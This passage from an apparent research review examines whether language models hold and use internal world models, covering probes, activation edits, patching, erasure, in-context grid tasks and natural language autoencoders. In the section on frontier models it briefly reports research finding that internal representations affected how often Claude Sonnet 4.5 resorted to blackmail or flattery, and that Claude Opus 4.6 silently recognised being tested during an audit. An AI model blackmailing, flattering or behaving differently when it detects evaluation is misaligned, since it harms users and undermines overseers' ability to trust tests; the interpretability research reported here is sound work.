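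To measure how well the probes located places within a country, Barenholtz subtracted the country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated what was left. A probe that put every French town at the centre of France would score 0. Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 0.06 and 0.05. For people's dates within a century, neither the word vectors nor the language models scored above 0.12. Most of Llama-2's advantage therefore came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

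Averaged word vectors also cannot distinguish places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore added entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. The table compares these entity vectors with two language models, using only the names that have an entity vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Median error, death |
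|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors' R² matches that of Pythia, a smaller language model, on places and is about level with Llama-2's on year of death. But their place estimates are much less precise. Pythia's median error is half as large, and Llama-2's is less than a third as large. The entity vectors also had an advantage because Barenholtz matched each name to the place or person it referred to, and because the vectors came from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the place names. The results show that fixed associations can support most of the decoding, but they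 don't rule out that Llama-2 has more than such associations.

A further test suggests that Llama-2's activations do contain some geography within countries that a linear function of the word vectors doesn't supply, though it is imprecise. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country alone, then trained a new probe on the remainder. This probe could no longer tell where in the world a place was, but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had done worse within countries because it was fitted to reduce overall error, which came mostly from differences between countries. Also removing what a linear function of the word vectors could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39.

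When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training, the probes for every representation, including Llama-2's, did worse on that continent than guessing the average position. Llama-2 did slightly better with historical periods, with an R² of 0.19 on a block of years left out of training, compared with −0.11 for GloVe.

A probe may succeed even when a model has no world model precise enough for the task. Suppose a model answers badly when asked for the distance between two towns, but a probe recovers both towns' coordinates fairly well from its activations. If a probe recovers them about as well from word vectors, the model may know only which country each town is in, which is too little to work out the distance. Surveys that count every successful probe would therefore overstate how many world models go unused.

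The control is less relevant to states that change during a text. Paris has the same coordinates in every document, so a fixed vector can store them. But the disc on C4 may be black after one list of moves and white after another, so a fixed vector for "C4" can't store its colour. Finding the colour requires processing the moves, which makes decoding a state like this more informative.

### Three ways to intervene on a represented state

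Suppose a model reads a story in which a guard locks a door, and a probe correctly predicts "locked" from the model's activations. A researcher can edit that state as follows:

1. Run the model on the story and stop at a chosen layer and position.
2. Change the activations h until the probe's prediction switches to "unlocked". With a linear probe, it is enough to add a multiple of the probe's direction w, so that h′ = h + αw. With a more complex probe, the researcher calculates which small change to h would bring the prediction closest to "unlocked", makes it, and repeats.
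3. Run the remaining layers on the changed activations, repeating the edit in later layers if necessary.
4. Compare the model's answer with the right answer for an unlocked door.

Patching tests whether activations matter without using a probe. The researcher writes a second story in which the only change is that the guard unlocks the door, runs the model on both stories, and copies the activations at one layer and position from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to fit an unlocked door, the copied activations carried something that affected the answer. Because they come from a run on real text, they are less likely to be values the network wouldn't normally produce. The drawback is that they carry every difference between the two stories, including the word "unlocks" itself.

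Erasure, which Matsutani and colleagues used on layouts learned from a prompt, removes the information without replacing it. The researcher subtracts the component along the probe's direction, checks that a newly trained probe can no longer recover the state of the door, and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. This test is less specific than an edit, which should produce a particular new answer, because many other kinds of damage can also lower accuracy.

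For this reason, researchers need to compare each intervention with a random one of the same size, in the same layer and at the same position. Suppose that erasing the lock's direction cuts accuracy from 90% to 60%. If erasing a random direction that carries as much of the activations' variation cuts it to 62%, nearly all of the loss comes from general damage. If the random erasure leaves accuracy at 89%, the lock's direction has a specific effect. Barenholtz used a similar control for the probes. Removing the part of Llama-2's activations that word vectors could predict lowered the probe's R² for places from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing equally variable random directions left it almost unchanged.

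### Othello moves that follow the edited board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited one square at a time in the network's representation of the board, for example by turning a white disc black, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. They counted as errors both illegal moves that the network predicted and legal moves that it missed. Measured against the new board, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it.

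They repeated the test with boards that no legal game could produce, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the legal moves for these positions, because the positions could never have arisen in training, so it must have computed the moves from the edited board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later recommended this sort of test for the causal condition in their definition.

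Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the directions for "mine" or "yours", which cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc from the board and left only 0.02 errors.

Even here, the board is only part of the mechanism. From about the thirtieth move, the network often found the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its complete board became correct, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the board in these later positions, the predictions still changed to match, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, or that it computes a rough answer early and refines it with the board. The board can therefore affect an answer that the network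 could largely have reached without it, so an edit can show that a representation has an effect but not that the network needs it.

### Weaker evidence for space in language models

Researchers have tested the maps in ordinary language models less thoroughly. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) addressed the lack of causal evidence in Gurnee and Tegmark's work. It studied two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, each with fewer than two billion weights. In the most relevant test, the researchers gave GPT-Neo the beginning of a sentence that named a place and asked for its country. They then changed the activations in the twelfth layer to move a probe's estimate of the place's coordinates closer to the truth or further from it.

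Moving the estimate closer raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it further away reduced accuracy to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates could not help much because GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do. They take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the model uses the coordinates.

The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. If the probe uses squared error, an edit that increases the error can continue indefinitely, because squared error has no maximum. Chen and colleagues took eighty steps in that direction, which can push the activations far outside their normal range and break all sorts of computations. A random change of the same size would help to distinguish this general damage from an effect specific to the information the probe reads. They did report that random noise had no effect in another test, in which they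 trained a classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. But because that classifier was not part of the model, the test shows only that coordinates in a middle layer affect what can be decoded from the last layer, not that they affect the model's own answer.

One edit in the classifier test moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the top answer didn't change. So a representation can push an output in the right direction without being strong enough to determine it, as in the "used badly" row of the toy example.

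Three years later, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined probes and interventions on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with seven or eight billion weights. The first task described where objects were relative to each other and asked about two objects the text had not directly compared. The second asked which way someone faced after several turns. The third gave a starting point and a list of operations, such as moves and rotations, and asked for the final position. The models had to choose an answer immediately, without reasoning first.

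In the version of Qwen trained as an assistant, probes for the relative positions of objects did best at layer 19, with an R² of 0.37. For the final position in the third task, the peak is 0.40 at layer 20 in the paper's table, but about 0.25 around layer 16 in its text. Both signals faded sharply towards the final layers. Probes recovered almost no information about which way someone was facing, and the model answered questions about this at close to chance.

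In the third task, An and colleagues then patched in activations that corresponded to a different position. The model's answers shifted towards the new position, most strongly when the patch was in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the last layers. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector with a few active features, to find features that responded to spatial information, and then switched these off. This reduced accuracy on the third task by 14.5%, while switching off non-spatial features had little effect. The model kept most of its accuracy, so either it also relied on something else or the features captured only part of the representation. The paper reports a larger fall of 29% for turns, but accuracy there was only about 28% to begin with, so the figure is hard to interpret.

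An et al. conclude that spatial representations have real effects but are poorly integrated into the final answer. The fading signal does not by itself show poor integration. If a model has worked out the position by layer 18 and selected option B by layer 24, its last layers can output "B" without using the position. Patches would then have an effect in the middle layers but not in the last ones, which is what the researchers observed. The peak scores are also low. An R² of 0.4 means that the decoded position was often badly wrong, and a model with inaccurate spatial representations will give wrong answers even if it uses them perfectly.

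Their results for Llama 3 probably don't show that the model had knowledge it failed to use. Probes did about as well as in Qwen, with an R² of 0.38 for relative positions and 0.39 for final positions in English, yet the model answered only 4% and 2% of the questions correctly. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test would do much better than that, so the model most likely didn't give its answers in the required form. If so, the low scores don't show whether it used its spatial representations.

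### Edits that work by the wrong route

An edit can change the output in exactly the predicted way even though the network normally ignores the information. In the toy network from the prison stories, the lock z₁ (+1 if locked, −1 if not) had no weight in the score, and only the key z₂ mattered. Now add a third number, d, which is 0 in every ordinary story, and let the score be

0·z₁ + 2·z₂ − 3·d

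The network still does not use the lock. Suppose a researcher trains a probe that computes z₁ + d, which is always right because d is always 0. The researcher then edits the activations for a locked-door story along the probe's direction until the probe's output matches that for an unlocked door. The direction weights z₁ and d equally, so the edit subtracts 1 from each. Changing z₁ from +1 to 0 has no effect, but changing d from 0 to −1 adds 3 to the score. In the story where the guard bolts the door, the score rises from −2 to +1 and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

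The opposite edit changes both unlocked-door stories to "no", so the answers match the edited lock state in all four stories. A researcher would conclude that the network uses the lock, but it never does in ordinary operation. The edit works by activating a normally inactive pathway. A random edit of the same size would probably not reveal the mistake, because few random directions would change d in the right way. Patching in the whole internal state from a matched story would reveal it, because d is 0 in both stories and so the answer would not change.

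A simpler version of the problem arises when an edit directly promotes the answer word. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table". Probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly. The paper then edited the activations by adding the direction for a different relation, and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the new relation in 74% of cases overall, but the rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left" and only 5% for "behind".

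They conclude that the model uses this spatial representation when it generates text. However, they added the direction at the last token before the model answered. Pushing the activations towards "left" there may make the word "left" more likely without changing any internal representation of where the object is. A better test would edit the object's represented location at an earlier token and then ask a question whose answer is a different word, such as which of two objects a person would reach first.

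Very strong edits raise a similar concern, because they can't show how much a feature contributes when its activation is in the normal range. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (2024). Researchers found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and held its activation at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature to produce its answers. The experiment shows that later layers can respond to the feature, but not how much the feature contributes to ordinary answers about San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz also cite a stricter criterion, which requires that the feature's role explain the model's successful performance. Edits within the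 normal range are better suited to testing that.

### Edits that fail, and what a null result supports

The opposite error is to miss a representation that the network does use, and the Othello network shows how this can happen. In one illustrated case, Li, Hopkins and colleagues flipped a disc in the fifth layer, but a probe on the next layer showed that the disc had returned to its original colour. The network kept the new colour only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Editing five layers in succession worked best.

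Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers before the network's moves changed, and they offer two explanations. Each layer adds to the activations without erasing the output of earlier layers, so later layers may still get the original information from elsewhere. Later components may also compensate when an earlier one behaves unusually. A researcher who edited only one layer and saw no change would have concluded that the network doesn't use its representation of the board, even though this network is one of the best examples of a used world model.

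A null result can also mean that the edit was too small, was made at the wrong position, or was based on the wrong encoding, as the early linear probes for black and white were. Taken alone, it shows only that changing this encoding by this amount, at these layers and positions, did not change this output on these texts.

A null result is stronger evidence that a model doesn't use a representation when the edit was more likely to detect use. Suppose the representation has a 50% chance of being unused before the test, and that editing an unused representation shows no effect 90% of the time. If the edit detects use 60% of the time, a null result raises the probability that the representation is unused from 50% to 69%. If it detects use 95% of the time, the probability rises to 95%.

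The best way to show that an edit is sensitive is to show that it works elsewhere in the same model. If changing the lock from "locked" to "unlocked" alters the next sentence of the story but not the answer to a later question about fire exits, the researcher can't explain the second result by saying that the edit never works. Editing several layers together, and checking that the later ones still carry the new state, reduces the chance that a copy or a repair has hidden the effect. The researcher should also measure how the scores of all the possible answers change, because recording only the top answer would have made the Tokyo edit look like a null result. If the output still doesn't change after these checks, it is reasonable to call the representation inert for that question.

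### Descriptions of activations in frontier models

Outsiders rarely have access to frontier models' activations, and most recent studies of them involve Anthropic's Claude models. Barenholtz discusses a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who decoded the emotion of a story's character from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Word vectors could separate emotions well in similar stories, even though the writer was told not to name the emotion, so decoding alone reveals little about the model. But Sofroniew and colleagues also reported that these representations affected the model's behaviour, including how often it resorted to blackmail or flattery. Barenholtz acknowledges that word vectors cannot explain this effect.

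Probes have another limitation in large models, which is that someone has to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary text. It uses two copies of the language model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance

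‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text, the text must contain much of the information in the activation. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of frontier-scale models. Anthropic's researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found signs that the model had recognised that it was being tested without writing this down. An ordinary probe could have found this only if someone had thought to train it to detect test recognition.

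Natural language autoencoders sometimes produce descriptions with false claims about the text the model has just read, and *From Correlation to Cause* notes that further training doesn't make these errors less common. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), therefore suggests too much accuracy when it describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method kept the gains and slowed the increase in unsupported details in three model families.

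A likely cause is that training rewards descriptions for distinguishing one activation from another, which does not require every claim to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. For each conversation, a scoring model used the description of an activation to compare the true account of that activation with eight rival accounts. When the rivals were accounts of other activations, the scoring model chose the true account in all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four claims changed, it chose the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the prison story, such a description might reliably identify a scene with a guard, a door and a key but be almost useless for telling whether the door is locked, which is the kind of detail world models often matter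 for.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the method to use several layers and positions together, which improved results on tests of whether descriptions reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. They also reduced the number of false claims. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but some got worse with further training. A developer who trains only for better reconstruction may therefore end up with a tool that is worse at finding unstated knowledge.

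Even a completely accurate description would not show that a model has an unused world model, because the verbaliser, like any powerful probe, may do some of the computation itself. If the activation encodes only that the guard turned the key twice, the verbaliser could infer that the door is unlocked and include that in its description, even though the model under study never made the inference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that researchers have already used the method to explain why a frontier model behaved as it did, which requires causal evidence as well as a readable description.

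A researcher could use the reconstructor to look for that evidence by changing "locked" to "unlocked" in a description, turning the new text into an activation, and inserting that activation into the model. They would have to compare the result with that of inserting an activation reconstructed from the unchanged description, because reconstructions recover only 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations.

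## Tests in which a model must learn a small world from its prompt

A probe that finds a map of the world's cities may be detecting associations between words that the model learned in training. Researchers can rule this out by generating a small world at random and revealing it only through the prompt. They also then know its exact layout. If the model's activations come to match that layout, researchers can test whether the model also uses it by asking a question whose answer depends on it.

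### A grid hidden in a random walk

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, scattered 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", over a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk, moving repeatedly to a word directly above, below or beside the current one and listing each word they reached. The model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, read only this list and had to predict the next word. Any neighbour of the current word was a valid answer.

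For each word, the researchers averaged the model's activations over its recent occurrences. They plotted the averages with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most. After a long enough walk, the plot showed a slightly uneven copy of the grid. In another test, the hidden layout was a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were still close together in layer 6 but far apart by layer 26.

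A model's existing associations between words remain when it learns a new layout from its prompt. When researchers arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the two strongest directions in the model's activations still showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order even though it was less prominent in the activations than the ordinary one.

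### Measuring the map in a world of four cells

Park and colleagues measured how well activations match a layout with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore the sum of the squared distances between neighbours, with each pair counted twice, and it falls as neighbours move closer together.

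For example, a two-by-two grid could have "apple" and "sand" in the top row and "code" and "pear" below them. Apple and pear are on a diagonal, so they are not neighbours. Each activation in this example has only two numbers, and the words start out arranged by meaning, with the two fruits close together. The squared distances between neighbours might then be 4 for apple and sand, 5 for apple and code, 5 for sand and pear, and 4 for code and pear. They add up to 18, and the energy is twice that, or 36.

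| Arrangement | apple | sand | code | pear | Energy | Energy ÷ total over all pairs | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 36 | 0.90 | −0.98 |
| As on the grid | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rows only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All identical | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined | undefined |

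The last row shows a trivial solution: the energy is zero because the activations no longer distinguish the words. Dividing the energy by the same sum over all pairs excludes this solution. The lowest possible ratio for this grid is 0.5, but activations that encode only a word's row in the grid also reach it. Lepori and colleagues therefore also report a distance correlation, which compares distances between activations with the number of steps between cells.

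In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganised activations allow the model to do the task. As a partial test, they moved the current word's activation to another word's position along the first two principal components. After this edit, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new position in 57% of cases on the grid, compared with 17% without the edit. Adjusting a third component raised this to 68%. They describe the causal link as strong but incomplete.

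### Copying can produce the same map

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes that the model does not need a map to predict the next word. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between positions. A previous-token head marks each word with the word before it. An induction head then finds earlier words marked with the current word and copies them. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so a copied word is always a valid step.

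Arditi reproduced the grid result and switched off attention heads in Llama. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered the probability on valid next words from about 90% to 40%, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 30%. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to about 85%. The plot still showed the grid without the induction heads, even though the model had become much worse at the task.

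The marking step could also create the map as a by-product, because it mixes information about a neighbour into each word's activation. Suppose the words in the four-cell example start out equally far apart, as random activations nearly are, and each then receives the average of its neighbours. Apple becomes apple + ½(sand + code), and pear becomes pear + ½(sand + code). Mixing adds the same vector to both, so the distance between them doesn't change, but the squared distance between apple and sand halves. The energy ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.5, its minimum, and the distance correlation is 1. Arditi obtained a visible four-by-four grid from 16 random vectors in the same way.

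A single round of mixing doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only late in a walk. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a possible reason. It proves that, under certain assumptions about attention, activations converge on smooth patterns like the grid as the context and the number of layers grow.

The model may still make some use of this by-product. Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* removed three directions that carried the grid in Llama, and the probability on valid next words fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions had no effect. Removing the grid's directions and switching off previous-token heads together hurt performance more than either did alone. This is a small replication on one arrangement of words, but like Park and colleagues' edits, it suggests that the directions matter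 somewhat for predicting the next word.

A grid in the activations therefore shows that the model has recorded which words appeared next to each other. An outside observer can read the whole layout from that record. But to find the word two cells below "apple", the model would also have to combine two neighbour relations in the same direction, and predicting the next word never requires this.

### The same map after a short delay

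Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use such a map for anything else. They used four open models trained as assistants: OLMo-2-13B and the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3. The layouts were grids of 16 or 25 cells and lines of 16 or 25 words. For lines, the models read random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition it was the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model continued it. In the other it was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens came between the last word of the walk and the prediction. The models reliably chose valid next words in the first condition but struggled in the second, and longer walks did not close this gap. Yet the map was about equally good in the two conditions, and if anything slightly better in the second, by both energy and distance correlation.

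Induction circuits would explain this result well. When the model continues the walk directly, the current token is the last word of the walk, and the circuit can look up what followed that word earlier. After the formatting tokens, the current token is a marker that never appeared in the walk, so the model must first find the walk's last word. If the models failed at that step, they may not have relied much on the map when continuing the walk directly either.

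### Two steps down

The second experiment used a task that a model can't solve by copying. After the walk, the prompt gave examples pairing a word with the word two cells below it, then asked for the partner of a new word. The model needs the examples because which way up the grid is can't be worked out from the walk alone. Lepori and colleagues also tried a one-step rule and, on the larger grid, a rule that moved two cells in one direction and one in the other.

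All four models did poorly. On the 16-cell grid, they scored about 40% with both the one-step and the two-step rule. For the one-step rule, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33%. For the two-step rule, only eight words have another word two cells below them, and the prompt used six of these pairs as examples. The examples and the question together use 13 of the 16 words, so a model that guessed among the remaining three would be right a third of the time without knowing the layout. A score of 40% is therefore weak evidence that the models used their map at all.

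The researchers then gave the models the coordinates of every word. Some models scored above 75% on the 16-cell grid with both rules. The models could rule out the same words as before, so the improvement must have come from the coordinates. This shows that these models could learn the rule from the examples. But the map in the activations is less exact than a list of coordinates, so a model might fail even if it used that map fully.

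Another measurement suggests that the process broke down after the map had formed, when only part of it carried over to the examples, where the model had to work out the rule. The energy of the words was higher in the examples than in the walk, which means that the same words matched the grid less well there.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models were failing to connect the examples to the walk. They put completed examples of the whole task first, with the same words in the same cells, but accuracy remained poor. They concluded that the representations are "largely inert". They inferred this from accuracy and the shape of the activations, without intervening on them, so they could not rule out that the map had some influence too weak to produce right answers.

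### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5

The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash walks of 1,500 words and let them think before answering. They did better than the open models, and some did fairly well on lines with the one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. This is probably because a model can rebuild a line in writing by joining pairs end to end, while on a grid it has to fit up to four neighbours around each word.

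Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt stated the grid, so they could learn the rule. They did well, but not perfectly, when asked what structure lay behind a walk. The marking accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if the model would have put the words in the wrong cells. Telling the models the grid's size and that the rule concerned positions raised accuracy on the two-step task, but not to 100%.

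These results don't show that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 had a map they failed to use. Lepori and colleagues could not read their activations, and the errors are just as consistent with the models never having worked out the layout. Most of the four models also did well on the delayed next-word test, where the open models had failed most clearly.

Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of thinking generally lowered its accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash often did better with no thinking, especially when predicting the next word on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that, without thinking, Flash had to rely on its activations instead of on faulty written reasoning. If so, thinking can sometimes keep a model from using a representation that would have given the right answer.

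### Worked demonstrations from other worlds

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues tried a different kind of prompt for the two-step task, placing up to 32 demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration had its own walk, example pairs and correct answer. The words were names of fruit, and the researchers put them in different cells in every demonstration, so the model could not reuse an earlier answer. The layouts were three rectangular grids, a triangular grid and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join).

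With more demonstrations, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters rose on all five layouts, then levelled off. It also rose when the demonstrations used different layouts from the question. Llama, Gemma and Ministral models gave similar results.

The researchers kept the final question fixed and trained probes to tell which words were neighbours. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random pair of neighbours above a random pair of non-neighbours, so guessing gives 0.5. In layer 20 of the smallest Qwen3 model, the probe scored 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The demonstrations had not improved the model's map, which was rough in both cases.

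The map's position among the activations changed as demonstrations were added. A probe trained on prompts without demonstrations scored only 0.71 on prompts with 16. Each probe reads a two-dimensional plane. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the planes for 0 and 16 demonstrations had an overlap of 0.34, and those for 16 and 32 had 0.83, so the map was settling into a stable position. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that later computation can read the map more easily in its new position. A direct test would be to shift the activations in the same way without demonstrations and see whether accuracy rises.

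Two other changes fit their explanation. With more demonstrations, the words in the question's example pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found the map degraded, matched the grid more closely. The models also gave more attention to the walk relative to the example pairs when producing the answer.

### Whether erasing the map matters more

To test directly whether the model uses the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased it from the model's representations of the words of the walk at every layer, in 20 rounds, training a new probe for each round. For comparison, they removed an equal number of random directions of the same size. The table gives the average fall in the log-probability of the right answer on the 16-cell grid. A fall of 0.1 means the probability dropped by about a tenth.

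| Model | No demonstrations: map erased | No demonstrations: random erased | 16 demonstrations: map erased | 16 demonstrations: random erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The damage from erasing the map, relative to random erasure, was greater with 16 demonstrations than with none in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Erasing the map did more damage than random erasure in nine combinations with 16 demonstrations, but in only one without demonstrations.

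Part of the effect arose because demonstrations made the models' answers less sensitive to disturbance in general, which made the damage specific to the map stand out. The damage from random erasure fell in all 15 combinations, while the absolute damage from erasing the map rose in only eight. However, the test may understate how much the models used the map, because the erasure was far from complete. A new probe still scored about 0.70 in layer 20 of Qwen3-4B afterwards.

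Even with these qualifications, the two studies together support the conclusion that whether a representation is inert depends on the prompt as well as the model. When the weights and the walk were the same and the map was equally good, the map had little detectable effect of its own under one prompt and a larger effect under another.

### Elimination and newer models

The gain in accuracy overstates how much more the models used the map. Matsutani and colleagues gave six example pairs on the 16-cell grid, which again left only three possible answers, and demonstrations made the models more likely to choose one of the three. When the researchers shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroyed the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement.

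That doesn't explain all of the improvement. When a model chose one of the three remaining words, it was right more often with demonstrations than without, and more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. The gap was modest for a small Llama model and much larger for three newer closed models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. These three also did clearly worse when the researchers shuffled the walk.

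GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations, even though it had to answer in one word without thinking. So at least one later model, given enough examples, can work out a hidden grid and apply a rule to it without writing anything down. This makes the collapse of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on grids a poor guide to current models, but the two tests are not directly comparable, because the earlier models thought before answering and had no worked demonstrations from other worlds. Since the newer models are also closed, it is unknown whether they form the map before they can use it.

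A model's architecture may also matter. Lepori and colleagues suggest that models might use such maps better if earlier layers had access to the information. Looped models do something like this by passing activations through the same block of layers several times. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a looped model with a standard one of the same effective depth and found that the looped model's predictions improved more as it read further into a text. But switching off induction heads also hurt the looped model more, so it may be better at copying from its prompt without being better at using a map.

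### Wrong answers alongside a correct reading

The grid experiments compare averages over many prompts. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* looks at individual errors in a simpler world, a list of six entities with a task assigned to each. After distracting text, the model must name one entity's task. At the end of training, Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, failed on 272 of 400 prompts. A probe found the right task on 225 of these errors, or 83%, while guessing among the six would give 17%. Early in training, the probe found it on only 23% of the errors.

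The researchers then pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. In the fully trained model this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The push towards the probe's answer also raised accuracy over all prompts from 32% to 75%, so it corrected more errors than it introduced.

Two further results complicate what looks like a strong case of unused knowledge. Much earlier in training, pushing towards the right answer already corrected 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's answer corrected only 56. So the push can produce an answer the model hasn't worked out, and a successful correction doesn't show that the model had an answer it wasn't using. When the researchers changed the wording of the prompts between training and testing, a decoder that read only the final state was right on 14% of the errors. It had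 few training examples, but the drop suggests that the high scores depend partly on which layer the probe reads and how closely the test prompts resemble its training prompts.

### From fruit grids to web pages

Matsutani and colleagues also tested demonstrations on three tasks closer to practical use. In ARC-AGI puzzles, the model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In Mind2Web, it must choose the next click or entry on a real web page. In Othello, it must give a legal next move. Demonstrations from other puzzles, websites and games improved performance on all three tasks.

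These gains are weaker evidence about world models than the grid results. The researchers did not probe or erase anything in these tasks, and demonstrations can also help by showing the expected answer format. The ARC-AGI scores count correct cells because the models solved few puzzles outright. Copying the input would get 51% of the cells right on the first version and 57% on the second. In Othello, choosing an empty square at random gives a legal move 41% of the time.

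Failure rates on hidden grids don't predict failure rates in ordinary use either. Most prompts state the relevant facts instead of hiding them in a random walk, and when Lepori and colleagues stated the grid, both Gemini models were almost perfect. The closest practical parallel is an agent that must infer the structure of an unfamiliar system from the parts it happens to encounter, such as a coding agent that opens files one at a time and has to work out how they depend on each other. Such an agent often starts without worked examples from other projects, and the open models used their maps least when they had no worked examples.

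## Tests of how a model generalises to new tasks

Most of the evidence that models lack coherent world models comes from their behaviour. Researchers take a network that does well on one task, change the task so that rules of thumb stop working, and see whether it still does well. If it doesn't, the simplest explanation is that the network has no coherent world model, but it may have represented the underlying situation and failed to use that representation.

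### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction without seeing a street map. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that became shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third on random walks through the city.

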